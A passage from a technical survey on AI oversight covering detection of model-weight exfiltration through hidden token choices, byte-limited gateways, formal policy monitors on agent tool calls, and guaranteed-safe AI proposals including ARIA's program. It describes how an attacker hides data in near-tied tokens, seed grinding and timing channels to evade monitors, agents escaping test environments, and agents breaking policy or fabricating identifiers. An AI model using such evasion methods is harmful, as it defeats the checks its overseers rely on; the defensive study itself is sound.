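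Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the rule as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. They resampled recorded answers into streams of 250. The alarm went off in at least 98 percent of the honest streams for each of four models, but in none of the streams from an attacker who did not know the seed. This attacker chose only among tokens that the model scored highly, so the check labeled them suspicious but never dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attack carried 0.12 bits per token, more than 0.08 bits, which is 0.5 percent of 16. The thresholds may differ from those behind the 0.5 percent figure, but the limit evidently depends on someone also responding when suspicious tokens become too frequent. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the scores of many tokens.

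Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a test that combines evidence from many answers. It looks for differences at positions where the top two tokens were not close, since rounding seldom explains those. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

> 1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is a weight fixed before the test sees the answer. The full test averages several versions with different definitions of "close". While the server is honest, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for the chance that the estimate of *q* was too low, we get a total false alarm risk of at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. This assumes that the questions continue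 to resemble those used to estimate *q*, but an attacker may be able to change the mix by sending their own.

The new test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can change tokens only where the candidates are nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B the test caught this attack in every stream at 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught it, even at 0.030 bits. If 1 TB of text leaves each day and a token takes up 2 bytes, 0.030 bits per token is about 1.9 GB a day. Stealing a 1 TB model would then take roughly 530 days, or 33 days after 16-fold compression. These results don't show that the attack could go unnoticed for that long, because a stream of 250 answers is a tiny part of a day's traffic. However, stealing a 32-byte key would take only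 about 8,400 tokens.

The verification scheme also depends on assumptions that recomputation can't check. The attacker must not be able to alter the logs, predict which answers the server will verify, send signals through timing, or influence the seed. An attacker who could retry until they got a convenient seed could hide a message in the choice of seed, and every token would still pass. Cryptographic proofs that each answer was computed correctly would require less trust, but according to Rinberg and colleagues, they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

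### The gateway and the building

Counting bytes is much easier to verify. All outgoing data would pass through a gateway, a small program with the specification

> In every period of 24 hours, the gateway forwards at most *B* bytes.

A gateway that limits output to *B* bytes a day but resets its count at midnight could forward *B* bytes just before midnight and another *B* just after. The count has to include packet headers and error messages, since they can carry hidden data just as the text can. It also doesn't include anything an attacker encodes in the timing of the answers, unless the gateway sends data at a steady pace.

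A proof for such a program should take far less work than seL4's did, and seL4 would be a good base for the program because it can deny every other component access to the network card. The engineers would also have to verify the card's driver, which seL4's proofs don't cover. Proving the code that recomputes answers correct would be less conclusive, because how often uncompromised machines disagree depends on the hardware and has to be measured.

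No proof about the gateway can show that it is the only way out. Copies of the weights may exist in backups and on development machines, and an employee with valid credentials could upload one to outside storage. Greenblatt also mentions staff smuggling out drives and thieves drilling through the walls. If ten data centers each hold a copy and have their own limit, an attacker who controls all ten needs only a tenth of the time. Someone also has to choose *B* sensibly and restrict who can raise it. People can establish these facts only by inspecting the installation, and must repeat the inspection whenever the equipment or its configuration changes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that agents had got out of test environments, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the additional monitoring that followed.

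An attacker who has taken over the data center may not need to move the weights. They could run the model there, without any monitoring, and send out only the results. An upload limit would do little to prevent this. Greenblatt considers it much less bad than losing the weights, but still capable of causing huge problems.

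## Rules on tool calls and what enforcing them costs

A limit on outgoing data does not stop an agent from misusing its own tools. A customer-service agent can cancel a booking against the airline's policy without sending any data out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines such mistakes on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, and the policy exists only as text in the model's instructions. In 78 percent of its failed tasks, GPT-4o mini, a small model, left the database in the wrong state without triggering an error message.

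Engineers can instead write the policy as formulas and have ordinary code check every tool call against them. This works well for rules about facts in a database but much less well for the rest of a typical policy.

### From a rule to a formula

Take the rule "Before canceling a booking, make sure the customer hasn't flown any part of it." To check it, software needs a trace of the agent's tool calls, with the arguments and result of each. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there is". In words, their formula is:

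> For every call *c* to *cancel_reservation*, there is an earlier call *d* to *no_flights_flown* with the same reservation number, and *d* returned "true".

Now suppose an agent makes these calls:

1. *get_reservation*(RES123) returns the booking.
2. *no_flights_flown*(RES456) returns "true".
3. *cancel_reservation*(RES123).

The third call breaks the rule because the agent checked the wrong booking. Another of their formulas requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. Checking this means recording where each value came from, much as the labels in CaMeL and FIDES do.

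A monitor enforces the formulas from outside the language model. When the model proposes a call, the monitor adds it to the trace so far and evaluates each formula. The call runs if they all hold; otherwise, the agent gets a refusal with a reason and can try something else. A clever prompt can change what the model proposes but not the monitor's code. The guarantee holds for any model, provided that every tool call passes through the monitor and the tools return accurate results.

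### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches one run and can only halt it can enforce safety properties and no others. The monitor decides from the steps it has seen, so it may halt a run only if no continuation of those steps would be acceptable. It must also halt every run that breaks the rule. Every violation must therefore be detectable after a finite number of steps, which is true only of safety properties.

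A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, it can't enforce a rule that every customer gets an answer within a minute, because it can't stop time from passing.

The result excludes any rule that something must eventually happen. One of the formulas in He and colleagues' tests requires an agent that has written a file to read it back. A monitor can refuse the write but can't make the agent read the file. It could refuse to let the agent finish before reading the file. That rule is a safety property, but an agent that never finishes also satisfies it. The result also excludes noninterference, because noninterference compares runs. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule on each run, as FIDES does when it blocks calls based on labels.

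Monitors for agents differ slightly from Schneider's because they usually refuse one call and let the run continue. This makes them more useful, but what happens after a refusal depends on the model. On one τ²-bench task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

### An airline's cancellation policy, clause by clause

In He and colleagues' version of the τ²-bench policy, an agent may cancel reservation *r* if

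> not *flown*(*r*) ∧ (*now* − *booked*(*r*) ≤ 24 hours ∨ *cabin*(*r*) = business ∨ (*insured*(*r*) ∧ *reason* ∈ {health, weather})),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, whose study used the original τ-bench, also count it as a violation if the agent changes a booking without verifying the customer's identity or getting explicit consent. Most companies would add that the agent should be helpful. The table shows what a monitor would need in order to check each clause.

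| Clause | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | Database |
| The customer booked within the last 24 hours | Database and clock |
| The booking is in business class | Database |
| The customer has travel insurance | Database |
| The reason is health or weather | The customer's word |
| The customer has proved who they are | Database, if the details came from the customer |
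| The customer agreed to the cancellation | An interpretation of the conversation |
| The agent was helpful | No agreed test |

The first four clauses are ideal for a monitor because the customer's account of the facts doesn't affect whether they are met. In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues' agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs when a check read the true time from the database, but in at most one run in 16 without the check.

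Suppose a customer booked RES123 in economy class 26 hours ago, bought insurance and has not flown yet. The booking is too old for the 24-hour rule and isn't in business class, so whether it can be cancelled depends on the customer's reason. The agent must refuse if the customer says their plans have changed, but can cancel if they claim to be ill. If the agent explains a refusal, the customer can change their story. The agent also fills in the *reason* argument, so a model that puts too much weight on completing the task could write "health" even if the customer never mentioned illness.

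The airline could ask for a doctor's certificate. The database would then show that a certificate exists, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was genuine. The monitor can guarantee only that, if the recorded reasons were true, every cancellation complied with the policy.

Rules on tool calls can enforce only part of an identity check. In one of Sah and colleagues' shop tasks, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, and the tool gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues propose requiring every identifier to appear in an earlier tool result. A rule that also accepted details typed by the customer would have blocked this lookup. A monitor could enforce that rule by comparing text, but the rule would not show that the person typing is the account holder.

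A plain "yes" is easy to recognize as consent, but "Fine, as long as I get all my money back" may or may not be consent to what the agent proposed. A person or a language model has to interpret that reply, and if a model does, the formula is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

No formula is even a good approximation of helpfulness. A company could count completed requests or good ratings, but an agent that canceled every booking on demand would score well on both. Attempts to define harm run into similar problems.

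### Triggers and permissions

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, has one of the simplest rule formats. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount is above a limit (the condition), it must ask the user to confirm (the response). Other responses include blocking the action or having the model examine its own behavior. Only some of these responses give a firm guarantee, because a model examining its own behavior may miss a violation.

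*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. AgentSpec also made driving agents comply with the rules in every case. Each rule took milliseconds to check.

Cedar is a language for permissions that Amazon Web Services released as open source. It was designed for ordinary applications, where it decides whether a given user may perform a given action on a given object. With an agent, the action is a tool call. One clause of the airline policy might look like this:

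```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel_reservation", resource)
when { resource.flown };
```

Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The language is deliberately limited so that tools can analyze a set of rules before anyone uses them and detect problems such as contradictory rules. Amazon publishes instructions for writing such policies in plain language on its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore.

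Cedar guarantees the same decision for the same request and data. But it has no memory of earlier requests, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) note in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. To enforce "look up the booking before canceling it", the surrounding program must record the lookup and pass that record to Cedar with the cancellation request. If the program fails to record something, Cedar will apply its rules correctly, but to wrong data.

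### Soteria's verified plans

Soteria, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, also has a monitor, but it first tries to find a plan that will never need one. Each tool has a contract, which states what must be true of its inputs and what it promises about its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise a confirmation number. A language model then writes a plan as a diagram of states, with a tool call or a condition on each step from one state to the next. Before the agent calls any tool, the verifier Dafny checks that

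- every call satisfies the tool's contract,
- the plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state, and
- every path through the plan satisfies the policy formulas.

One faulty plan looks up the booking, calculates its age and cancels it if it is less than a day old. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks for flown flights. The error message goes back to the planner, which can try up to eight more times. For standard procedures such as refunds, the planner reuses small plans that Dafny has already verified. With these, 65 of 68 plans for airline tasks passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

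Planning in advance also helps enforce the requirement that the agent read the file back. Dafny can reject any plan in which a path to completion omits this step, which a monitor can't do while the agent is working. However, this approach requires plans without loops.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so the monitor checks every call. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another way forward in the plan's remaining steps. In a test with GPT-5.4 mini on the 50 airline tasks, there were 12 violations with verified plans but no monitor. Adding the monitor removed all of them and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50 to 60 percent.

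He and colleagues compared Soteria with four alternatives on 207 tasks, using four models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed without a violation. Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files, documents and a command line.

| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 52.0 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| AgentSpec | 56.0 | 37.7 | 9.3 |
| Soteria | 88.0 | 90.4 | 18.6 |

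Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark. This is largely expected, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. They had checked those formulas by hand, but when they audited the results they still found that some were wrong and others were missing. Zero violations therefore means that the agent obeyed the final formulas, which may still differ from the policy.

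The gain in completed tasks is more impressive. Even if we ignore violations, Opus completed only 64 percent of the airline tasks without enforcement, against 88 percent with Soteria. On Toolathlon, however, enforcement reduced completion from 30.2 percent to 18.6 percent. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with Soteria instead of 32, because Soteria makes a new plan whenever the customer says something. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

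### Rules written by a language model

Someone has to turn the policy into formulas. He and colleagues had a language model draft them, then went through the policy clause by clause to correct the draft and fill gaps. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 to 41 formulas. Researchers hope that autoformalization, the automatic translation of natural-language requirements into a formal language, will make the manual step unnecessary.

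Mondl and colleagues, who work at the security company Sondera, described a pipeline for this in June 2026. It takes an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any policy documents, and produces Cedar rules:

1. Ordinary code derives a schema from the tool descriptions, which lists the actions and data that rules may refer to.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes candidate rules.
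3. Cedar's own tools check these for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect.
4. A second language model judges whether the rules match the original text.
5. Objections go back to the first model, which revises the rules.

Steps 1 and 3 are dependable, but they don't check whether a rule has the right meaning. That check depends on step 4, in which one language model evaluates another's work.

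Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with electronic medical records. An earlier team had written an 88-rule policy for the benchmark and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the full policy and applied them to recordings of agents at work. The generated rules blocked more than the hand-coded ones did, so Mondl and colleagues conclude that the generated rules cover more of the policy.

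This conclusion may be right, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. On ordinary, harmless tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A rule that forbade all changes would have blocked 100 percent. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient and to get confirmation before writing. The agents in the recordings had no chance to ask for confirmation after a refusal, so nobody knows how many would have recovered. Of the 29 rules that fired, Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed 14 from the earlier team's code rather than the policy text.

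A benchmark with known correct answers gives a better measure of translation. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is one for PDDL, a language that describes planning problems. For example, a model might get a description of some towers of blocks and an instruction to turn each tower upside down. The model has to express the starting position and the goal in PDDL, and a conventional program can then find the moves. To grade a translation, Planetarium converts it and the reference answer into graphs, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the two graphs match apart from the names of the objects.

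GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time and a solvable problem 94.4 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task reached 34.2 percent. A planner can therefore easily end up correctly solving the wrong problem. Many of the errors were fairly superficial, however, because the models kept adding object types that the domain did not have.

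Dantas and colleagues cite this range as evidence that specification is the main bottleneck for verifying agents, but the figures were from 2024 and already out of date. In September 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues reported in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got the meaning right in 93 to 100 percent of about 60 Planetarium problems. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini did so in 27 to 42 percent.

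Models may not translate a company's policy equally well, because the benchmark's descriptions are already close to formal statements and the model receives a finished list of the possible actions and relations. On problems with times and quantities, the two strong models matched the reference answer at most a quarter of the time, although some of the other answers may have been correct in a different form. More importantly, a company has no reference answer to compare with, since it wouldn't need the translation if it had one. Rosa and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 mini as a judge instead, and it agreed with a human reader on 13 of 24 translations, hardly better than chance. A stronger model would probably judge better, but someone would still have to read the rules to be sure it was right.

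### The verifier tax

Blocking a forbidden call doesn't complete the customer's task, even when the rules are right. In a study published in March 2026, Sah and colleagues measured how often agents both avoid forbidden calls and complete the task. They compared a plain agent with two versions that divide the work between a planner, an actor and a verifier, with the same language model filling all three roles. The verifier can reject a proposed call, and in the version called Triad-Safety it is given the policy rules. After three rejections in a row, the agent makes the last proposed call anyway.

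They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench. With three repetitions, there were 2,970 runs in total. A task counted as safely completed if the final database was correct and an audit found no violation along the way. The table shows percentages of all tasks.

| | Plain agent: completed | Plain agent: safely | Triad-Safety: completed | Triad-Safety: safely |
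|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

When GPT-OSS-20B ran the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the forbidden calls, yet almost no tasks ended safely. Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the extra work that verification causes. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

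The rate of safe success (SSR) in the table was already close to zero without enforcement, and with Triad-Safety it stayed the same or rose slightly. The results in the table show that a verifier can fail to make a weak agent safe, and that it adds a lot of overhead. They don't support the view of other writers that the tax makes safe success rarer, which Dantas and colleagues list as "Enforcement reduces SSR".

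The 94 percent is also puzzling, because nearly all the tasks that the agent completed contained a violation. If the verifier had stopped nearly every violation, most of those tasks should have been clean. Sah and colleagues point to the proposals that went through after three rejections, but only 28 runs reached that limit. Most likely, the verifier and the audit checked for different things. The audit found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, and the verifier probably let most of these pass. The verifier was a language model reading text, so the study provides little evidence about monitors that evaluate formulas.

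Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the tax as "Very Low", the bottom of their scale, because it comes from one study on one benchmark and the main numbers have no confidence interval. The rating means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Seven of the nine claims they graded got this rating. The survey itself also missed ten earlier studies, which were found when its search was repeated.

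### When blocking helps

Later results look substantially different. In July, Reddy and colleagues added four short checks, written in ordinary code, that run before the τ²-bench airline tools. One checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, and another checks whether the agent has read a record before changing it. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same improvement. The stronger GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though they ran that test only once. The checks needed no extra calls to a language model.

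Blocking helped here because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong and so fails the task, while an agent stopped in time can still get it right. In Sah and colleagues' study, most violations left no trace in the final database. An agent that guesses a customer's identity and then changes the right order still counts as completing the task, so blocking the guess can only lower its score unless it then asks the customer.

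Dantas and colleagues report a similar gain for Agent-C, which prevents the model from generating a forbidden call and has it generate a permitted one instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent and task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Together with Soteria's results, this suggests that agents do better when enforcement also offers them a permitted next step. These studies used stronger models and different definitions of a violation than Sah and colleagues did, so they don't show how much of the difference in results is due to better enforcement.

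A check written in code can also be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls and was right every time. The baggage fee check blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate, and the agent did better without it. The researchers wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, so the checks may do worse on new ones.

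In the retail tasks, the tools already refuse many forbidden requests. Adding the checks there lowered success from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, mainly because a mistake in one check blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools can avoid duplicate checks by building the rules into the tools.

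## The proposal for AI with guaranteed safety

A monitor can block a tool call that breaks a rule, but it doesn't predict what a permitted call will do. An agent that trades electricity could follow every rule about its tools and still cause a blackout. To rule out a blackout, engineers need a formal model of the power grid as well as rules for the agent. Some prominent AI researchers want the developers of powerful AI to build such models of the world and prove that, within them, the AI is very unlikely to do serious harm.

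Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the first and boldest version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems*, where they called proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). They wrote that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", so people could require even an inscrutable AI to prove that each action it recommends is safe. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans drugs that lack them. But drug companies get their figures from trials on patients, not from a formal model of the body, so the comparison supports careful testing at least as much as proof.

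### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more careful version. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles, but only as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test. Their alternative has three parts:

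- The world model is a formal model of the AI's surroundings. For each state and action, it gives the possible next states and their probabilities. Where nobody knows the probabilities, it gives a set of candidates, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable and how much risk of the others people will tolerate. "Safety" here covers any important requirement and not just safety properties in the technical sense.
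- The verifier is a program that works out whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

A typical guarantee would read:

> Under every set of probabilities that the world model allows, the chance that the AI causes harm within *n* steps is at most δ.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine each output before it takes effect. The definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser than the name suggests, because it also allows a risk estimate that becomes accurate only as the verifier gets more computing time. Such an estimate may be too low when somebody relies on it.

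Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against models by people | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
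| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomized tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
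| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The levels in each column are ordered by how much safety they would provide if they worked, so the highest level isn't necessarily a realistic target. The formulas for the airline's cancellation policy are a level 3 specification, while asking a language model whether a call fits the written policy is level 2. A level 5 world model suits software whose correctness doesn't depend on its surroundings, such as a sorting function. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They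 would let one system mix levels, for example by combining a strict model of its sensors with a looser model of the people it deals with.

### Balancing an island's electricity grid

*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a British research program, lists grid balancing among the promising applications. For example, a small island might have a grid that runs at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when the island produces more power than it uses, and falls when it produces less. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. An AI controls a battery that can supply or absorb up to 40 megawatts.

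Let *x* be the difference from 50 hertz, *u* the power that the battery supplies (negative when it absorbs power), and *w* the surplus or shortage on the rest of the grid. With invented but plausible figures, the world model for each second is

> *x*′ = *x* + 0.01 × (*u* + *w*), where *w* can be anything from −20 to 20.

This model makes no attempt to predict what customers will do. It only limits the mismatch, and the verifier considers every value within the limit. The worst mismatch moves the frequency by 0.2 hertz, so an action is acceptable if

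> *x* + 0.01 × *u* is between −0.3 and 0.3.

Suppose the frequency is 50.45 hertz and the AI proposes to sell 10 megawatts from the battery because prices are high. The sum is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the verifier rejects the proposal. If the AI proposes to absorb 20 megawatts instead, the sum is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 and the verifier accepts. Absorbing 20 megawatts is enough even at 50.5 hertz, and supplying 20 megawatts is enough at 49.5 hertz. There is always an acceptable action, so the permitted range is an invariant of the model, however the developers trained the AI.

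The proof has a gap because the model has no variable for the battery's charge. If a surplus lasts for hours, the battery fills up and can't absorb any more, but the verifier still approves actions that a full battery can't carry out. Engineers could fix this by adding the charge to the model, along with a limit on how long a surplus can last.

The limit on *w* can also fail, for example when a power station suddenly shuts down. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

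> (1 − ε)^*n*.

If the island's model fails in at most one second in ten million, the formula gives 99.1 percent for a day but only about 4 percent for a year. The formula is also valid only if the risk at each step stays below ε whatever has happened before. A storm that brings down several power lines in an hour would violate this condition.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving the AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. They also want a monitor that compares the world model with what is happening, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. Turning the AI off would not be enough, because a grid without a controller is not safe either. For the same reason, Ammann suggests measuring the AI's risk against what would have happened if it had done nothing.

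A real grid has far more variables, and a neural network might control it, so nobody could work out the acceptable actions by hand. Ammann's program is betting on certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check. One kind gives every state a danger score that is never negative and meets two conditions:

- Every forbidden state has a score of at least 1.
- From any other state, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score, under all the probabilities that the world model allows.

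The chance of ever reaching a forbidden state is then at most the score of the starting state. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance is at most one in a thousand. Researchers can train a second neural network to produce the scores, and a small trusted program only has to check the two conditions.

### Advice and the open internet

The island's AI affects the world through one number, and a meter shows the result within a second. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such controllers with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Recommending a common painkiller can be harmful depending on the user's kidneys and other medicines, so the world model would have to include these. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Both requirements also need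 a definition of harm, and people don't agree on what counts as harmful.

The proposal would handle people much as the island's model handles customers, by allowing a range of behavior and requiring safety across all of it. On the island, this reduces profit slightly. When an AI gives advice, the range includes a reader who takes twenty tablets instead of two, and a verifier that accounted for this reader would reject almost every useful answer. Narrowing the range requires predicting what people will do, which the method was supposed to avoid.

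An agent on the open internet also sends requests to software that its developers have never seen, and some of the people who run that software may be trying to defeat the agent. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often power stations fail, but such records are a poor guide to ε here because an attacker can look for a situation that the model gets wrong and create it on purpose.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

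In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about the physical behavior of AI. If such proofs were practical, a drone maker would already be selling drones that provably can't crash. Engineers did verify software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proof covered only errors inside the program. Missions to Mars have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20 percent of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

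Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, while a body has about 36 trillion. A simulation also needs a starting state, and measuring one may be harder than writing the model. Google researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

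A critical commenter on the post objects that nobody proposed to simulate whole bodies. Among the easy early applications, Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no biology but offers no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list. However, Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, so Dickson's objection applies to it in full.

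The comment is on firmer ground in saying that Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than the 2024 proposal. Dickson attributes to both papers the hope of failure rates of zero, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues accept a limit on the probability of failure. They reply to doubts about world models in several ways:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it honest.
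- Every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them where regulators can dispute them.
- If AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then the world must be predictable enough for people to build good models too.

The first two replies are right, but they don't show that the resulting guarantees would be strong. The third is weak. A burglar can reliably rob a house without predicting everything that happens in the city, because the burglar needs only one route that works and can adjust along the way, while a verifier has to account for every route to harm. Even if the AI has an accurate model of the world, people may not be able to read it.

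Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to do much of the work. Language models could write world models as programs for experts to audit, or find cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Dickson doubts that even AGI would help enough in time. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, which removes much of the difficulty with the verifier. But it can't supply measurements that nobody has taken, and the experts' audit may now be the slowest step. Conservative limits and narrow domains therefore answer Dickson more convincingly, but they confine the method to systems like the island's grid.

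Dickson also objects that nobody can check from afar whether a proof about deployed hardware still applies. Anyone can recheck the proof, but a regulator in another country can't see whether the operator has replaced a sensor. In response, Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so it can no longer identify itself as the approved device. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this kind of verification to nuclear treaties, but those have relied heavily on inspectors visiting the sites, which tends to support Dickson's objection. Ammann still considers it an open problem how someone who receives a proof can know that it concerns the system in question.

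### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple, known as davidad, launched it in 2024. He planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that released only outputs with a safety guarantee, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

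ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which together are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. A later version of the list shows that at least seven had closed by September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announced another £14.2 million for the software platform and for tools that help people write and review specifications. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect what society wants. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

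The plan has changed twice. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit that would train AI to write the models and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said he had canceled this because every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, and he thought ordinary AI companies would soon provide most of these abilities anyway. The money went to the tools instead.

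ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan depended on the most dangerous AI not becoming openly available, and that this hope had proved false. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use equally powerful AI without one. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient to attacks.

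These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right about world models, but it does postpone the experiment that could have tested his claim. In its account of the program, ARIA mentions no AI that controls real equipment under a quantitative guarantee. Security software is also much easier to prove things about, since its world model may need to describe little more than the processor and what an attacker can do.

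ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay announcing the effort, describes eight-week sprints, each followed by an independent team's attack on the results. These attacks are a sensible precaution because people have often found bugs just outside the verified part of a system. The program runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

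## Attempts to define harm, deception and corrigibility

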